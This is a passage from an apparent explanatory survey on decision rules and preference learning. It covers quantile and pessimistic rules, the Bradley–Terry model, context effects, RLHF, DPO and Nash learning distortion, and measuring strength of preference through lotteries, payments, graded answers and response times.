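Suppose the omelette outcomes have utilities 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, from worst to best, and that a fresh egg and a rotten egg are both fully plausible. The pessimistic values are 0 for breaking the egg into the omelette, 0.4 for breaking it into the cup and 0.2 for throwing it away, so the cook uses the cup. If the plausibility of a rotten egg falls to 0.1, the values become 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and the cook breaks the egg into the omelette. Both choices seem sensible, but the rule is coarse, because the omelette and the cup tie whenever the plausibility of a rotten egg is between 0.2 and 0.6.

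The pessimistic rule still uses more than the separate rankings of states and outcomes. Fargier and Perny give an example with two states, whose plausibilities are 1 and 0.5. One act yields the best of four outcomes in the more plausible state and the worst in the other. A safer act yields the second-best outcome in the more plausible state and the third-best in the other. If the four utilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the first act has the higher pessimistic value, 0.4 against 0.3. If they are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the safer act has the higher value, 0.7 against 0.6. The outcomes are in the same order in both cases, but their utilities have changed relative to the plausibilities.

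In the umbrella decision, suppose dry weather has plausibility 1 and rain has plausibility ρ. Leaving the umbrella then has a pessimistic value of 1 − ρ and taking it has a value of u, so the person should take it if u is greater than 1 − ρ. Expected utility gives the same condition with the probability r in place of ρ. The pessimistic rule requires no averaging, but the person still needs the missing information, which is how u compares with a likelihood.

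Finding that out requires questions about bets. For a related theory, *Statistical Decisions Using Likelihood Information Without Prior Probabilities* (Giang and Shenoy, 2002) proposes showing someone a number drawn from one of two bell curves, centred on −1 and 1. The person says how much they would pay for a bet that yields $1 if the centre is −1 and nothing otherwise. Their answer matches a sum of money to the number's likelihoods under the two curves. This is close to using lottery tickets to find u, so the common scale saves little effort for anyone who hoped to ask only about outcomes that are certain.

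### Choosing by the median or another quantile

A person who has numerical probabilities but only a ranking of outcomes can use a quantile rule, which chooses the act whose α-quantile ranks highest. An act's α-quantile is the outcome at which the probabilities, added up from the worst outcome to the best, first reach α. With α = 0.5, the rule chooses the act with the best median outcome. Charles Manski proposed the rule in a 1986 working paper, *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, which he published as an article in 1988.

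Suppose one option is a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 60 and a 40 per cent chance of an outcome with utility 0. The other option is a certain outcome with utility 50.

| Utilities | Median: gamble | Median: certain | Mean: gamble | Mean: certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60 | 50 | 36 | 50 |
| Squared | 3,600 | 2,500 | 2,160 | 2,500 |
| Cubed | 216,000 | 125,000 | 129,600 | 125,000 |

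The gamble has the higher median in every row, but the choice based on the mean switches when we cube the utilities. Manski proves in general that an increasing transformation can't change how two acts compare on a given quantile. It keeps the outcomes in order and doesn't change their probabilities, so the same outcome remains the quantile.

The drawback is that the median rule ignores how bad the gamble's bad outcome is. If that outcome has a utility of −1,000 instead of 0, the gamble's mean falls to −364, but its median is still 60. A patient who followed the median rule would choose an operation with a 60 per cent chance of full recovery and a 40 per cent chance of death over a treatment that guaranteed an almost full recovery.

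Lowering α makes the rule more cautious. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, shows that the rule picks the act with the best worst case at α = 0 and the act with the best best case at α = 1. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) notes that the choice of quantile plays the role that the shape of the utility function plays in expected utility. At α = 0.1, the patient would refuse the operation, but would still accept one with a 9 per cent chance of death.

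In the umbrella decision, a person with quantile α takes the umbrella when the chance of rain is at least α. Apart from ties, someone who maximises expected utility with u = 1 − α does the same. Ruth could therefore be using α = 0.1 and Jim α = 0.8. But under the quantile rule, changing the middle outcome doesn't change α. If Ruth's middle option were a walk in heavy boots that she hated almost as much as a soaking, she would still choose it over a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome. An expected-utility maximiser would give the boots a much lower u and take the chance.

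The results of Fargier and Perny don't apply to quantile rules, because these rules don't compare acts state by state. Each act has one quantile, so cycles are impossible, and F, G and H all tie with a median of 2. But quantile rules violate the sure-thing principle. Suppose three states are equally likely and the acts are (3, 1, 3) and (2, 2, 3). The medians are 3 and 2, so the first act ranks higher. If we change the shared result in the last state from 3 to 1, the medians become 1 and 2, and the second act ranks higher.

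A quantile rule can also tie two lotteries when one is clearly better. Lottery L from the previous section stochastically dominates lottery M, but both have the second-best outcome as their median. Manski breaks such ties by comparing another quantile, and then another if necessary. At α = 0.65, L's quantile is the best outcome and M's is the second-best, so the rule picks L. For L and K, which the ranking could not separate, L has the better median but K has the better 0.1-quantile. The decision therefore depends on α, which the person has to choose without help from the ranking of outcomes.

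Manski also studied a rule that maximises the chance of an outcome above a chosen threshold. This rule too uses only order, but Arrow had pointed out that it is equivalent to maximising expected utility with a utility of 1 above the threshold and 0 elsewhere. In the umbrella example, u must then be either 0 or 1.

Quantile rules are essentially the only ordinal rules that never prefer a stochastically dominated act, according to a 2009 theorem by Christopher Chambers that Rostek cites. They can also be used when averages can't, as in the St Petersburg game, whose average payment is infinite. The game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), pays $2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Its median payment is $2 and its 0.9-quantile is $16.

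Rostek gives another advantage of the median, which applies when a planner combines many people's answers. Suppose ten citizens each say how dense a road network they want, from 0 to 1, and the planner builds to the average answer. Under her assumptions, anyone who wants less than 0.45 does best to answer 0, and anyone who wants more than 0.55 does best to answer 1. If the planner uses the median instead, nobody gains by exaggerating.

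### What each rule gives up

| Rule | What it needs besides a ranking of outcomes | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting rule with ordinary probabilities | Which of two events is likelier | Freedom from cycles |
| Lifting rule with plausibilities | A plausibility ranking of states | Caution, or the ability to decide |
| Pessimistic or optimistic rule | A common scale for plausibility and utility | Independence from questions about bets; fine distinctions between acts |
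| Quantile rule | Numerical probabilities and a chosen α | The sure-thing principle; any account of how bad the outcomes below the quantile are |

For someone who has probabilities and only a ranking of outcomes, a quantile rule looks like the best of these. It always gives an answer, never produces a cycle and makes the attitude to risk explicit. But Rostek warns against using it where the spread of outcomes is a concern, and judging whether the spread matters usually requires some idea of how much worse the bad outcomes are. If a patient can say only that death is worse than a slow recovery, a doctor cannot yet tell whether the median is a safe guide.

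## Whether inconsistent answers reveal strength of preference

People who can only say which of two outcomes they prefer may still reveal how strongly they prefer it, because they sometimes contradict themselves. If people make more mistakes when two outcomes are close in utility, the rate of mistakes measures the difference in utility.

In the Bradley–Terry model, a utility difference of d gives a choice rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), so rates of 73, 88 and 95 per cent correspond to differences of 1, 2 and 3. Unlimited answers from one walker about the three outcomes would therefore determine u without any questions about lotteries. In the earlier example, choice rates of 70 and 80 per cent give a u of 0.62. We don't need to know how error-prone the walker is, because extra noise shrinks both differences in the same proportion and leaves u unchanged.

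We can infer strength of preference from inconsistent answers only if we know the curve that links utility differences to choice rates and that curve applies to every pair. We also need either repeated answers about each pair or a model that can combine answers about different pairs.

### The curve behind the choice rates

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B are the ratio of their strengths. Utility is usually the logarithm of strength, but it could also be the strength itself, a version that Zhao and colleagues call Bradley–Terry with linear scores. Both versions can produce the same choice rates, so we couldn't tell which is right from any number of comparisons.

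The two versions can still lead to opposite decisions. With choice rates of 70 and 80 per cent, the strengths of A, B and C are 9.33, 4 and 1. If utility equals strength, B's place on the scale from 0 to 1 is (4 − 1) / (9.33 − 1) = 0.36, compared with 0.62 under the usual version. When the chance of rain is 50 per cent, the walker should take the umbrella under the usual version and leave it under the other.

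If choice rates depend only on the difference in utility, a rate of 80 per cent implies a larger gap than a rate of 70 per cent, even if we don't know the curve. B is therefore closer to A than to C, and u is above 0.5. This is enough to decide when the chance of rain is 50 per cent, but not when it is 30 per cent, because u must then exceed 0.7.

With more outcomes, we could order more gaps. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) cites Suppes and Winet's theorem that a complete ordering of the gaps determines utilities up to a positive affine transformation. The theorem needs a rich set of outcomes, with something close to a midpoint between any two. Zhao and colleagues object that we would have to know the curve in advance, which is right for three outcomes but too strong for a long, finely graded list. The practical obstacle is precision, because we would need about 150 answers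 on each pair before a difference between 70 and 80 per cent amounts to two standard errors.

Even an algorithm given the curve can do badly if utility equals strength. Consider the earlier language model, which has 100 strategies and can't distinguish between its queries. Suppose the queries fall into 100 equal groups, and in each group a different strategy is worth 1,000 times as much as any other. The algorithm can work out this ratio exactly from the choice rates. But multiplying every utility in one group by the same number doesn't change the rates, so the algorithm can't determine which groups matter.

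However the algorithm chooses, it picks at least one strategy, say strategy 7, with a probability of at most 1 per cent. Suppose strategy 7 is worth 1 on the queries in group 7, the other strategies are worth 0.001 there, and all utilities in the other groups are a billion times smaller. Always using strategy 7 then yields an average of 0.01, while the algorithm averages at most 0.00011, a ratio of about 91.

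In Theorem 3.4, Zhao and colleagues prove that when any pretrained model faces far more queries than it has strategies or categories, its worst-case loss grows in proportion to the number of strategies. The loss grows faster than in their theorem for noiseless comparisons, where growth follows the square root, because here some queries can matter far more than others. Under the usual version of the model, low stakes would produce choice rates close to 50 per cent.

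### Easy choices and important ones

Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of chatbot answers. In the first pair, the answers are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. The worse answer loses nearly every comparison in both pairs, so a Bradley–Terry fit assigns the two improvements equal importance.

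Large utility differences are hard to estimate partly because people so rarely choose the worse option. They do so about once in 150 comparisons at a utility difference of 5, and about once in 22,000 at a difference of 10. If 100 people compared each pair, there would be about a 50% chance that nobody chose the worse option even at the smaller difference. The estimate of a large difference therefore depends heavily on the penalty or prior.

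More judgements wouldn't solve the rest of the problem, because how consistently people choose depends on how easy the choice is. The answer with the spelling mistake loses because the answers are otherwise identical, so nothing offsets the mistake. The two laptops of nearly equal weight in an earlier example had the same effect.

An important difference can also be hard to spot. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers notice that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, and the others pick at random. The safe answer then wins 80 per cent of comparisons, which corresponds to a utility gap of 1.4. If the answer with the spelling mistake loses 99 per cent of comparisons, its gap is 4.6, so the fitted model gives the spelling mistake more than three times the weight of the dangerous dose.

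Zhao and colleagues have a similar doubt about training models to reason. People may consistently prefer an answer without backtracking even if the backtracking is only a small inconvenience to them, and their consistency doesn't show how much backtracking helps on harder problems. Whitfill and Slocum also report that the amounts people would pay for better answers fit the Bradley–Terry assumptions poorly.

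### Choices that depend on the other options

Choice rates can also change while people's utilities stay the same. *Preference Learning of Latent Decision Utilities with a Human-like Model*, by De Peuter, Zhu and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example in which people choose between a trip to Paris and a trip to London, both with free coffee. Seventy per cent choose Paris and 30 per cent choose London. When the same London trip without coffee is added as a third option, the share choosing London with coffee rises to 40 per cent.

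The Bradley–Terry model can't produce this result, because in that model a new option takes a share of the choices from both existing ones. Before the change, Paris was 0.85 above London with coffee in log-odds. Afterwards, Paris had at most 60 per cent of the choices, so the gap was at most 0.41. The estimated strength of preference fell by more than half, although neither trip changed. Psychologists call this a context effect, and have observed such effects in individuals as well as in group averages.

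One response is to model how people choose in more detail. In a model that Howes and colleagues proposed in 2016, people have stable utilities but only noisy estimates of them. They also compare the options one attribute at a time, sometimes making mistakes, and then choose the option with the highest expected utility given both kinds of evidence. For example, London with coffee is clearly better than London without it, which is a reason to raise the estimate for London with coffee.

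The calculations are too slow for routine use, so De Peuter and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate them. They compared the result with the standard Bradley–Terry model and two variants. One variant uses only the attributes that differ most among the options, and the other adjusts the weight on each attribute according to the options' average attributes. They also tested a version of the cognitive model with shifting weights.

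In one dataset, people judged which of two voting districts was more compact, and small groups separately ranked six sets of districts. The prediction error below is the negative log-likelihood of choices not used to fit the models, so lower is better. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Model | Prediction error | Agreement with separate rankings |
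|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 3,432 | 0.16 |
| Bradley–Terry, most variable attributes only | 3,432 | 0.22 |
| Bradley–Terry, shifting weights | 3,305 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive model | 3,371 | 0.62 |
| Cognitive model, shifting weights | 3,276 | 0.53 |

The cognitive model predicted choices only about 2 per cent better than Bradley–Terry, but its utilities ordered 81 per cent of district pairs the same way as the separate rankings, compared with 58 per cent for Bradley–Terry. Bradley–Terry with shifting weights predicted choices better than the basic cognitive model but agreed much less with the rankings. Predicting choices well is therefore weak evidence that a model's utilities are right.

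However, the rankings test only the order of the districts. De Peuter and colleagues also had to restrict the extra parameters of the more flexible models, partly with prior knowledge, to get utilities that agreed with the rankings.

The cognitive model also predicted choices between hotels and between rental properties better than all three Bradley–Terry models. The property data contained at least 530 answers from each person, enough to fit the models to each person separately, so disagreement between people could not be mistaken for context effects. In a test that used only 25 of each person's answers, both cognitive models predicted the remaining choices of 75 people significantly better than the alternatives.

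The exception was a dataset of choices among six hypothetical cars, where Bradley–Terry with shifting weights did best. De Peuter and colleagues suspect there were too few sets of cars to train their networks. They have not applied the model to chatbot answers, which people have to read and interpret before comparing.

### One answer for each pair

Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically compare any two answers only once, which isn't enough to estimate a choice rate. A model has to combine that comparison with judgements about similar pairs.

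Suppose 100 people each compare a short answer with a long one, each on a different topic, and 73 choose the short answer. A model that uses only length would put short answers one unit above long ones. The split could arise because people waver on every topic, with a 73 per cent chance of choosing the short answer. It could also arise because they firmly prefer short answers on 73 topics and long answers on the other 27, in which case the gaps in utility could be any size. We can't tell these explanations apart without repeated comparisons on the same topic.

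Still, single comparisons can contain some information about the distance between items, because every item has to fit on the same scale. Suppose someone compares ten items by answering one question for each of the 45 pairs. The answers will contain many cycles if the items are nearly equal, but will give an almost perfect ranking if they are far apart. A Bradley–Terry fit will put the items close together in the first case and spread them out in the second, even though nobody has answered the same question twice.

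Kaufmann and colleagues make this kind of argument in their appendix. They accept that a standard reward model can learn strength of preference only by generalising between comparisons, but argue that such models learn a significant amount about utility gaps from choices alone. They cite studies in which the time people took to choose correlated with the utility gaps a model had learned from their choices. This is useful evidence because the models learned those gaps without using the times.

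They also suggest using a Bradley–Terry model trained on a full dataset as a substitute for the true utilities when testing models trained on part of it. This can show how quickly a method approaches the full fit, but not whether the full fit has the right distances between utilities. If labellers catch spelling mistakes more reliably than dangerous doses, training on more of their answers will make the model's estimate of the trade-off more precise but still wrong. Practical models probably learn some strength of preference when the items are similar and equally easy to judge. They are less reliable for trade-offs between very different improvements, which is where a developer most needs the information.

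### When the noise is disagreement

Most preference datasets combine answers from many people, so a 73 per cent choice rate for A over B may contain no noise. Perhaps 73 per cent of people firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. The Bradley–Terry fit still puts A one unit above B.

Pooling different people's answers can mislead even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose again that utilities are between 0 and 1 and that each person's log-odds are β times the difference in utility, with β equal to 5. One person in five gets utility 1 from response A and 0 from response B, while everyone else gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B. The minority choose A 99.3 per cent of the time, and the majority choose B 62 per cent of the time. Overall, each response wins about half the comparisons, as if everyone were indifferent, yet the average utility is 0.2 for A and 0.08 for B.

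This happens because the logistic curve flattens as the difference in utility grows. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the minority's choice rate only about four times as far from 50 per cent. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled choice rates can't reliably show which of just two responses has the higher average utility unless the curve is a straight line.

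Averaging would cause no trouble if the probability of choosing an option rose in a straight line with its utility. Gölz and colleagues describe an earlier model by Caragiannis and Procaccia in which each person votes for one option, and the probability of voting for an option equals its utility to that person. The number of votes for each option then estimates its total utility.

Many answers from the same person would also help, because we could estimate that person's utilities separately. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some conditions on the form of people's utilities, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the types of people in a population. We cannot sort people into types using a dataset with only one unlabelled answer from each person.

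A Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled answers ranks responses by Borda count, so each choice counts equally, however much the person cares about it.

Many developers discard even the choice rates and record only which response most people preferred. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A majority of 51 per cent counts the same as one of 99 per cent, so any information that inconsistent answers held about strength of preference is lost.

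### How much pooled comparisons can lose

Gölz and colleagues calculate the distortion of three ways of training a language model on pooled comparisons. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model and then trains the language model to score highly on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is equivalent to RLHF in their analysis. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers win at least half their comparisons, on average, against those of any other permitted model, and it does so without scores.

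Let D be the earlier limit on what any method can guarantee when each person answers one question, which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Nash learning achieves this limit, and the proof is short. Let U(x) be the average utility of option x across everyone. For any two options x and y,

(x's win rate against y) − 1/2 ≤ β × (L × U(x) − ℓ × U(y))

Here L is 1/4, the slope of the logistic curve at zero, where it is steepest, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β, which is 0.099 when β is 5. The curve lies below the line with slope L for a person who prefers x, and below the line with slope ℓ for a person who prefers y. Utilities are never negative, so the inequality holds for each person, and averaging over people preserves it.

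Let x be the model that Nash learning produces and y the permitted model with the highest average utility. The win rate of x against y is at least one half, so the left side is at least zero. Therefore, U(y) is at most L / ℓ times U(x), and L / ℓ equals D.

The proof for RLHF has to use the inequality twice, which gives a weaker guarantee. The numbers in brackets are for β = 5.

| Method | Any response allowed | Model must stay close to the original |
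|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | D (2.5) | D (2.5) |
| RLHF and DPO | More than D, at most D² (6.4) | Can grow exponentially with β |

Developers usually do keep the trained model close to the original, and this can hurt RLHF. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and β is again 5. For 97 per cent of people, C has utility 1, A has 0.2 and B has 0. For the other 3 per cent, B has utility 1, and A and C have 0. Almost every comparison includes C, but the original model hardly ever produces C, so the trained model can effectively choose only between A and B.

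Against C, B wins 3.6 per cent of comparisons and A wins 3.2 per cent, because the few people who love B nearly always choose it. The reward model therefore scores B above A, and RLHF trains the model to produce B, even though A's average utility is 0.19 and B's is 0.03. When β is 10, RLHF still chooses B even if A's average utility is 500 times B's, as it is when A's utility for the majority is 0.1 and the minority is 0.02 per cent of people. Nash learning chooses A because it compares A with B directly, and A wins 71 per cent of those comparisons when β is 5.

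This example depends on people comparing responses that the original model rarely produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the comparisons come from the original model's own responses. If the two responses in each comparison are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed β. Gölz and colleagues see a risk for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

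They consider the worst case for Nash learning quite reasonable. If, one time in a hundred, a person chooses the worst possible response over the best, β is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train a model that can respond differently to different groups of users, and prove that it achieves the limit D in every group at once. Actual losses can be much smaller than this limit. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the model is allowed to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

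They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, the average distortion was 1.28 with Nash learning and 1.08 with their method, or losses of about 22 and 7 per cent of the best achievable average utility. Because the comparisons were simulated from ratings, the experiment measures the utility lost to disagreement between people, but it doesn't test whether people's own inconsistencies follow the Bradley–Terry curve.

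## Measuring strength of preference with lotteries, payments and ratings

Inconsistent answers are only indirect evidence of how strong a preference is, so some researchers ask about strength directly. They offer people lotteries, ask what an improvement is worth in money, or let people say that one option is "slightly" or "much" better. Others record how long people take to answer. Each method has its own bias.

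### The standard gamble

Decision analysts call the earlier search for u with lottery tickets the standard gamble. An efficient search sets the lottery's chance of the best outcome halfway between the lowest and highest values that u could still have. Ruth, whose u is 0.9, would answer like this:

| Chance of the best outcome | Ruth's choice | Remaining range for u |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Middle outcome | 0.5 to 1 |
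| 0.75 | Middle outcome | 0.75 to 1 |
| 0.875 | Middle outcome | 0.875 to 1 |
| 0.9375 | Lottery | 0.875 to 0.9375 |

Each consistent answer halves the range, so four answers leave a range 1/16 wide, and its midpoint is at most 1/32 from the true value. By contrast, twenty comparisons between sure outcomes left a standard error of 0.23.

If Ruth's only decision were whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 30 per cent, asking whether she prefers the middle outcome to a 70 per cent chance of the best one would be the same as asking whether she would take it. The standard gamble is worth the effort when we can use the resulting number in other decisions.

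The halving also relies on every answer being right. Suppose Ruth's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, which means she would pick the worst outcome over the best less than once in a hundred times. She then answers the first question correctly 88 per cent of the time, but the last two, where the options are almost equally good, only 53 and 55 per cent of the time. All four answers are right in about 17 per cent of searches, and in 40 per cent the final range lies entirely below 0.75. The search can't correct a mistake, so a careful questioner repeats the early questions, where a mistake causes the largest error.

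### The certainty effect

Random errors average out over many repetitions, but a systematic bias does not. The best-known evidence of one is the Allais paradox, named after the economist Maurice Allais. Suppose the best outcome is $5 million, the middle one is $1 million and the worst is nothing. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, this means that

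u > 0.1 + 0.89 × u

so u is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Yet many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million, which means that 0.11 × u is less than 0.1 and u is below 0.91. The two choices differ only in an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, which both options include in the first choice and neither includes in the second. According to the independence axiom, a shared chance should make no difference.

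The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky measured a similar effect in *Prospect Theory* (1979), using hypothetical prizes in Israeli pounds. When they offered 95 people a choice between 3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of 4,000, 80 per cent took the certain prize. When they divided both chances by four, to 25 per cent for 3,000 and 20 per cent for 4,000, only 35 per cent chose the smaller prize. For someone who maximises expected utility, both choices depend on whether the utility of 3,000 is above 0.8, on a scale where winning nothing is 0 and winning 4,000 is 1, so the two percentages should have been the same. Kahneman and Tversky called this the certainty effect, because people give extra weight to an outcome that is certain.

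In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), they described the pattern with a curve that turns each probability p of a gain into a decision weight:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight equals the probability. The median γ among their 25 graduate students was 0.61, which gives a 90 per cent chance a weight of 0.71 and a 10 per cent chance a weight of 0.19. Someone with this curve who values the middle outcome at 0.71 will be indifferent between it and a 90 per cent chance of the best outcome, so the standard gamble will put u at 0.90.

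As a remedy, McCord and de Neufville proposed in 1986 to replace the certain outcome with another lottery. For example, we could offer a 25 per cent chance of the middle outcome against some chance q of the best one, and estimate u as q / 0.25. The same person would be indifferent when q is about 12.4 per cent, which puts u at 0.50. This avoids the certainty effect, but here its estimate is as far from 0.71 as the standard gamble's. We could correct either estimate if we knew the person's curve, but estimating the curve takes more questions, and the median curve will be wrong for many individuals.

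The best number depends on its purpose. The umbrella decision is itself a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery, so 0.90 correctly predicts what this person will do. If they think their weighting of probabilities is a mistake and want advice that avoids it, 0.71 is better.

### Willingness to pay

Another way to measure an improvement is to ask how much someone would pay for it. Suppose a walker would pay £8 to walk with the umbrella instead of getting soaked, and another £2 to stay dry with free hands. If utility rises in a straight line with money, walking with the umbrella is 8/10 of the way from the worst outcome to the best, so its utility u is 0.8.

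Whitfill and Slocum used this method to collect strength of preference, which their theorem shows is missing from comparisons. Their dataset, CardinalPrefs, contains over 25,000 judgements from five labellers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers. The labellers saw a prompt and two chatbot responses from existing datasets, put the better response on top and entered the most they would be happy to pay to get it instead of the other. They said that choosing and entering an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone, but this figure is anecdotal, not timed.

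Some of the amounts look sensible. One labeller valued a full answer about data structures at 6.34 when the alternative was the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". In another pair, both answers accurately explained the term "nuclear family", and the better one was worth only 0.13 more.

Whitfill and Slocum then developed cardinal DPO, a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO) that penalises the squared difference between the payment and the gap in the two responses' implied rewards. On examples that neither method had trained on, its squared error in predicting payments was 55.92 per cent lower than that of ordinary DPO. This shows that the payments follow a pattern that a Bradley–Terry fit to the choices doesn't fully capture. It doesn't show that the payments measure utility, because the test also used payments as the correct answers. If labellers had entered larger amounts for longer responses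 whatever their quality, a model trained on payments would have predicted those amounts too.

They also argue that payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. This argument is weak because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the noise in a choice between two given responses, and doesn't restrict how utility gaps vary from one pair to another.

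### Training on payments

The three fine-tuning experiments are better evidence, since they test the trained models' choices. In the first, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which whole model they preferred. Training could only change how the two were mixed. In 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, cardinal DPO gave more weight to the model the labeller preferred, or to either one if the labeller liked them equally. Ordinary DPO did so in 83.3 per cent. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed, the figures were 91.7 and 33.3 per cent. This experiment directly tests whether payments help with trade-offs between prompts. However, the labellers who judged the models had also supplied the payments, so they may have judged the models by adding up the amounts in their heads. Whitfill and Slocum had also piloted several designs,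 and expanded this one after seeing promising results.

The second experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on simulated preferences, using an existing reward model as the true utility. Cardinal DPO received the exact difference in reward for each pair, while ordinary DPO received only the sign of that difference. With the starting model's average reward set to zero, cardinal DPO's final average reward was 50 per cent higher than ordinary DPO's. It also did better after 2,000 training steps than ordinary DPO did after more than 14,000. This is strong evidence that accurate measurements of preference strength are valuable, but real labellers cannot supply exact differences.

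In the third experiment, the same language model was trained on the real payments. The accuracy figures measure how often the trained model's implied rewards ranked the preferred response first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another language model, supplied the importance scores and separated improvements in substance from those in style.

| Measure | Ordinary DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all pairs equal | 51.1% | 51.6% |
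| Accuracy, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Accuracy, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Accuracy, improvements in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Accuracy, improvements in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chatbot benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

We would expect this pattern if payments directed training towards larger improvements. But the accuracy figures are close to chance, and Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for them. The results also depend heavily on how strongly training penalises moving away from the original model. With a much weaker penalty, cardinal DPO's payment-weighted accuracy was 75.6 per cent, against 47.2 per cent for ordinary DPO. With a stronger penalty, the figures were 28.2 and 22.8 per cent. Cardinal DPO scored higher in each case, but we can't say how large its advantage would be in other settings.

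### What the payments assume

The payments in these experiments were hypothetical. Whitfill and Slocum cite a 2005 meta-analysis to argue that hypothetical and real payments usually don't differ greatly. But the meta-analysis covered other goods, and people have little experience paying for one chatbot response over another.

Their theory also assumes that utility is linear in money, so that an improvement worth $10 is twice as good as one worth $5. This is reasonable for small sums but doubtful when an improvement is worth a large part of someone's income, because each extra dollar is then harder to give up. For example, the amount a person would pay to avoid a fatal dose depends on how much money they have.

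To make different labellers' answers comparable, Whitfill and Slocum divide each person's amounts by their standard deviation. This removes differences in wealth, but also any real differences in how much they care. In some versions, the labellers gave one reference improvement a value of 1 and judged the others relative to it, instead of using money. On a small set that several labellers judged, they agreed about 67 per cent of the time.

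The labellers also said what they themselves would pay, but the theorem is about a developer choosing between models, whose strength of preference may differ. A labeller who doesn't take a particular drug might pay little to correct its dose, while a developer with millions of users would pay a great deal. This difference matters most for the rare and serious errors that payments are supposed to reveal.

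### Graded answers

Many labellers already say whether a response is slightly better, better or much better than another. These grades are ordinal, so we can't tell from them whether "much better" is twice or ten times as much as "slightly better". Developers have often chosen the weights by hand, for example by counting the strongest grade three times as heavily as the weakest.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, estimate the numbers from the data instead, using a standard statistical method called ordinal regression. Let d be the difference in reward between two responses. The model adds logistic noise to d, and a set of thresholds divides the line of possible results into grades. The chance of a grade no higher than k is

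1 / (1 + e^(−(t − d)))

where t is the threshold between grade k and the next one up. Training adjusts the reward model and the thresholds together to make the labellers' grades as likely as possible.

For example, suppose the thresholds are at 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching negative thresholds for the other response. If d is 1, a labeller says "about equal" 20 per cent of the time, "slightly better" 24 per cent, "better" 26 per cent and "much better" 12 per cent, and prefers the other response 18 per cent of the time. If d is 3, "much better" rises to 50 per cent. A grade therefore gives more information about d than a plain choice, but converting it into a distance still depends on the assumed noise.

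Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on two datasets with seven grades, then tested them on two benchmarks. The version of the new method with matching positive and negative thresholds had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. Methods with hand-picked numbers were best in four, and another version of the new method was best in one. On 448 new pairs, the model with matching thresholds predicted the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one grade 72.5 per cent of the time. When they added thresholds to the older reward models after training, the best results were 16.1 and 48.7 per cent.

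In one comparison, the new method made 282 ranking errors and a plain Bradley–Terry model made 433. The average size of an error, measured by how far the worse response scored above the better one, was 87 per cent smaller with the new method. The number of errors is the more reliable comparison because each model's rewards have their own scale. Halving all of a model's rewards would halve the size of its errors without correcting any.

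Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately corrupted the labels by shifting every label by one grade. The average benchmark score stayed between 0.81 and 0.85, compared with 0.84 for clean labels, which they present as evidence of robustness. The result also suggests that the benchmarks are a poor test of strength of preference, because they check only which response scores higher.

The method also uses the same thresholds for every labeller. If one says "much better" readily and another hardly ever does, the same grade from each reflects different strengths of preference, just as one reviewer's 7 can be another's 5.

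### Response times

People tend to answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response times might indicate strength of preference without any extra questions. But some people answer faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank, by Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares times only within groups of similar answers, such as those from one labeller, and uses only the order of those times.

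Suppose a labeller prefers A to B after 1.2 seconds and C to D after 2.3 seconds. The method ranks the first comparison above the second, then puts an imaginary comparison with a utility gap of zero at the bottom. It treats the list as a Plackett–Luce ranking in which each comparison's score is its utility gap. If the gaps are 2 for A over B and 0.5 for C over D, the chance of this ranking is

e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.46

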